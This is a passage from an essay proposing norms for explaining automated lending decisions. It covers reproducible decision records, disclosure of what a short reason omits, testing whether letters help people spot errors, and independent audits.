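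The record should contain the applicant's data, the version of the system and its output, so that someone can run the decision again. A list of reasons would be a poor substitute, because explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. A shared record would also make contradictions easier to catch, such as when CK was refused despite her good credit standing.

The automated check that Van den Bulck and colleagues ran on narratives suggests that companies could compare letters with a record cheaply, though they would have to pay to store old versions of a system and protect the personal data in the records. This norm also has a gap, because a letter that mentioned only Ana's missed payment would match the record and pass an automated check unless the check also looked for omissions.

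A fourth norm, also from Abiri's idea of layered information, is to disclose the simplification and offer more detail. The evidence for general warnings is discouraging, however. The law students trusted the bail model despite a warning, and Facebook told users there might be other reasons they saw an advert but not what those reasons were. Abiri adds that badly organised disclosure can confuse people and reduce their trust.

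Disclosure would probably work better if it said what the main reason leaves out. Ana's lender could write:

"We refused your application mainly because you have not lived at your address for long. Without that, you would have just reached the pass mark. Your income and a missed payment also counted against you. You can ask us for the full list of points."

This version takes under 50 words and warns her that she has no points to spare. The wording is an inference from Sullivan's test, and researchers would have to check whether applicants understand it. The lender might get more complaints, because the letter reveals a rule that some people will think unfair. Many applicants will never ask for the full list, so the short version has to be adequate without it.

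### Testing letters and checking them from outside

A fifth norm concerns how companies choose among possible letters. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose that researchers treat understanding as a set of abilities. That suggests testing what people can do with an explanation instead of asking whether they like it. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest checking whether non-experts can identify errors and tell when to ask for a human review.

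A lender could give volunteers a mixture of sound letters and faulty ones, some of which might contain a wrong date or rely on a forbidden factor. The lender should count false alarms as well as the faults people notice, because otherwise a letter that made everyone suspicious would get the best score. If 60% of people questioned the faulty letters and 55% questioned the sound ones, the explanations would hardly have helped people tell them apart. The same test could show whether two-sided explanations help rejected applicants.

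The other half of this norm, that companies should not select explanations by approval, is an inference from Herman's warning and from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about incentives. Companies could still use ratings to identify letters that people find unreadable or insulting. But if two letters are equally readable, the company should prefer the one that helps people notice faults, even if people like it less.

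This would be expensive, since every major change to a letter might need a test with several hundred people. Lenders also have little reason to look for explanations that produce more justified complaints. They could also run the test on people who are unlikely to notice anything, the problem John-Mathews raised.

That is one reason for a sixth norm, to let an independent party check. Bordt and colleagues want outside examiners to test decisions directly. Lima and colleagues argue for binding regulation, because companies can adopt superficial ethical measures to avoid it. Abiri proposes an impartial second look with published deadlines and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual decision.

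Applicants could do some of the checking themselves. Huang and Grote suggest letting them test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the system, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the kind of decision involved. This goes beyond the interactive questioning that made some law students distrust the bail model, because the case worker could suggest questions the applicant might never think to ask, such as one about Ana's address.

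This kind of access has several drawbacks. With enough questions, someone could reconstruct the lender's model or infer private information about other people, so Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions. Wealthier applicants may be better able to use what they learn to improve their results. Case workers cost money, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate when a company doesn't want to find its own mistakes.

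An outside examiner should also check letters that nobody has complained about, since people who believe a misleading reason are unlikely to complain. This is an inference from how persuasive explanations work. The review need not be expensive. If 5% of a lender's letters gave a misleading main reason, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The examiner would then need to rerun those 60 decisions with the stated reason removed to see whether the results changed.
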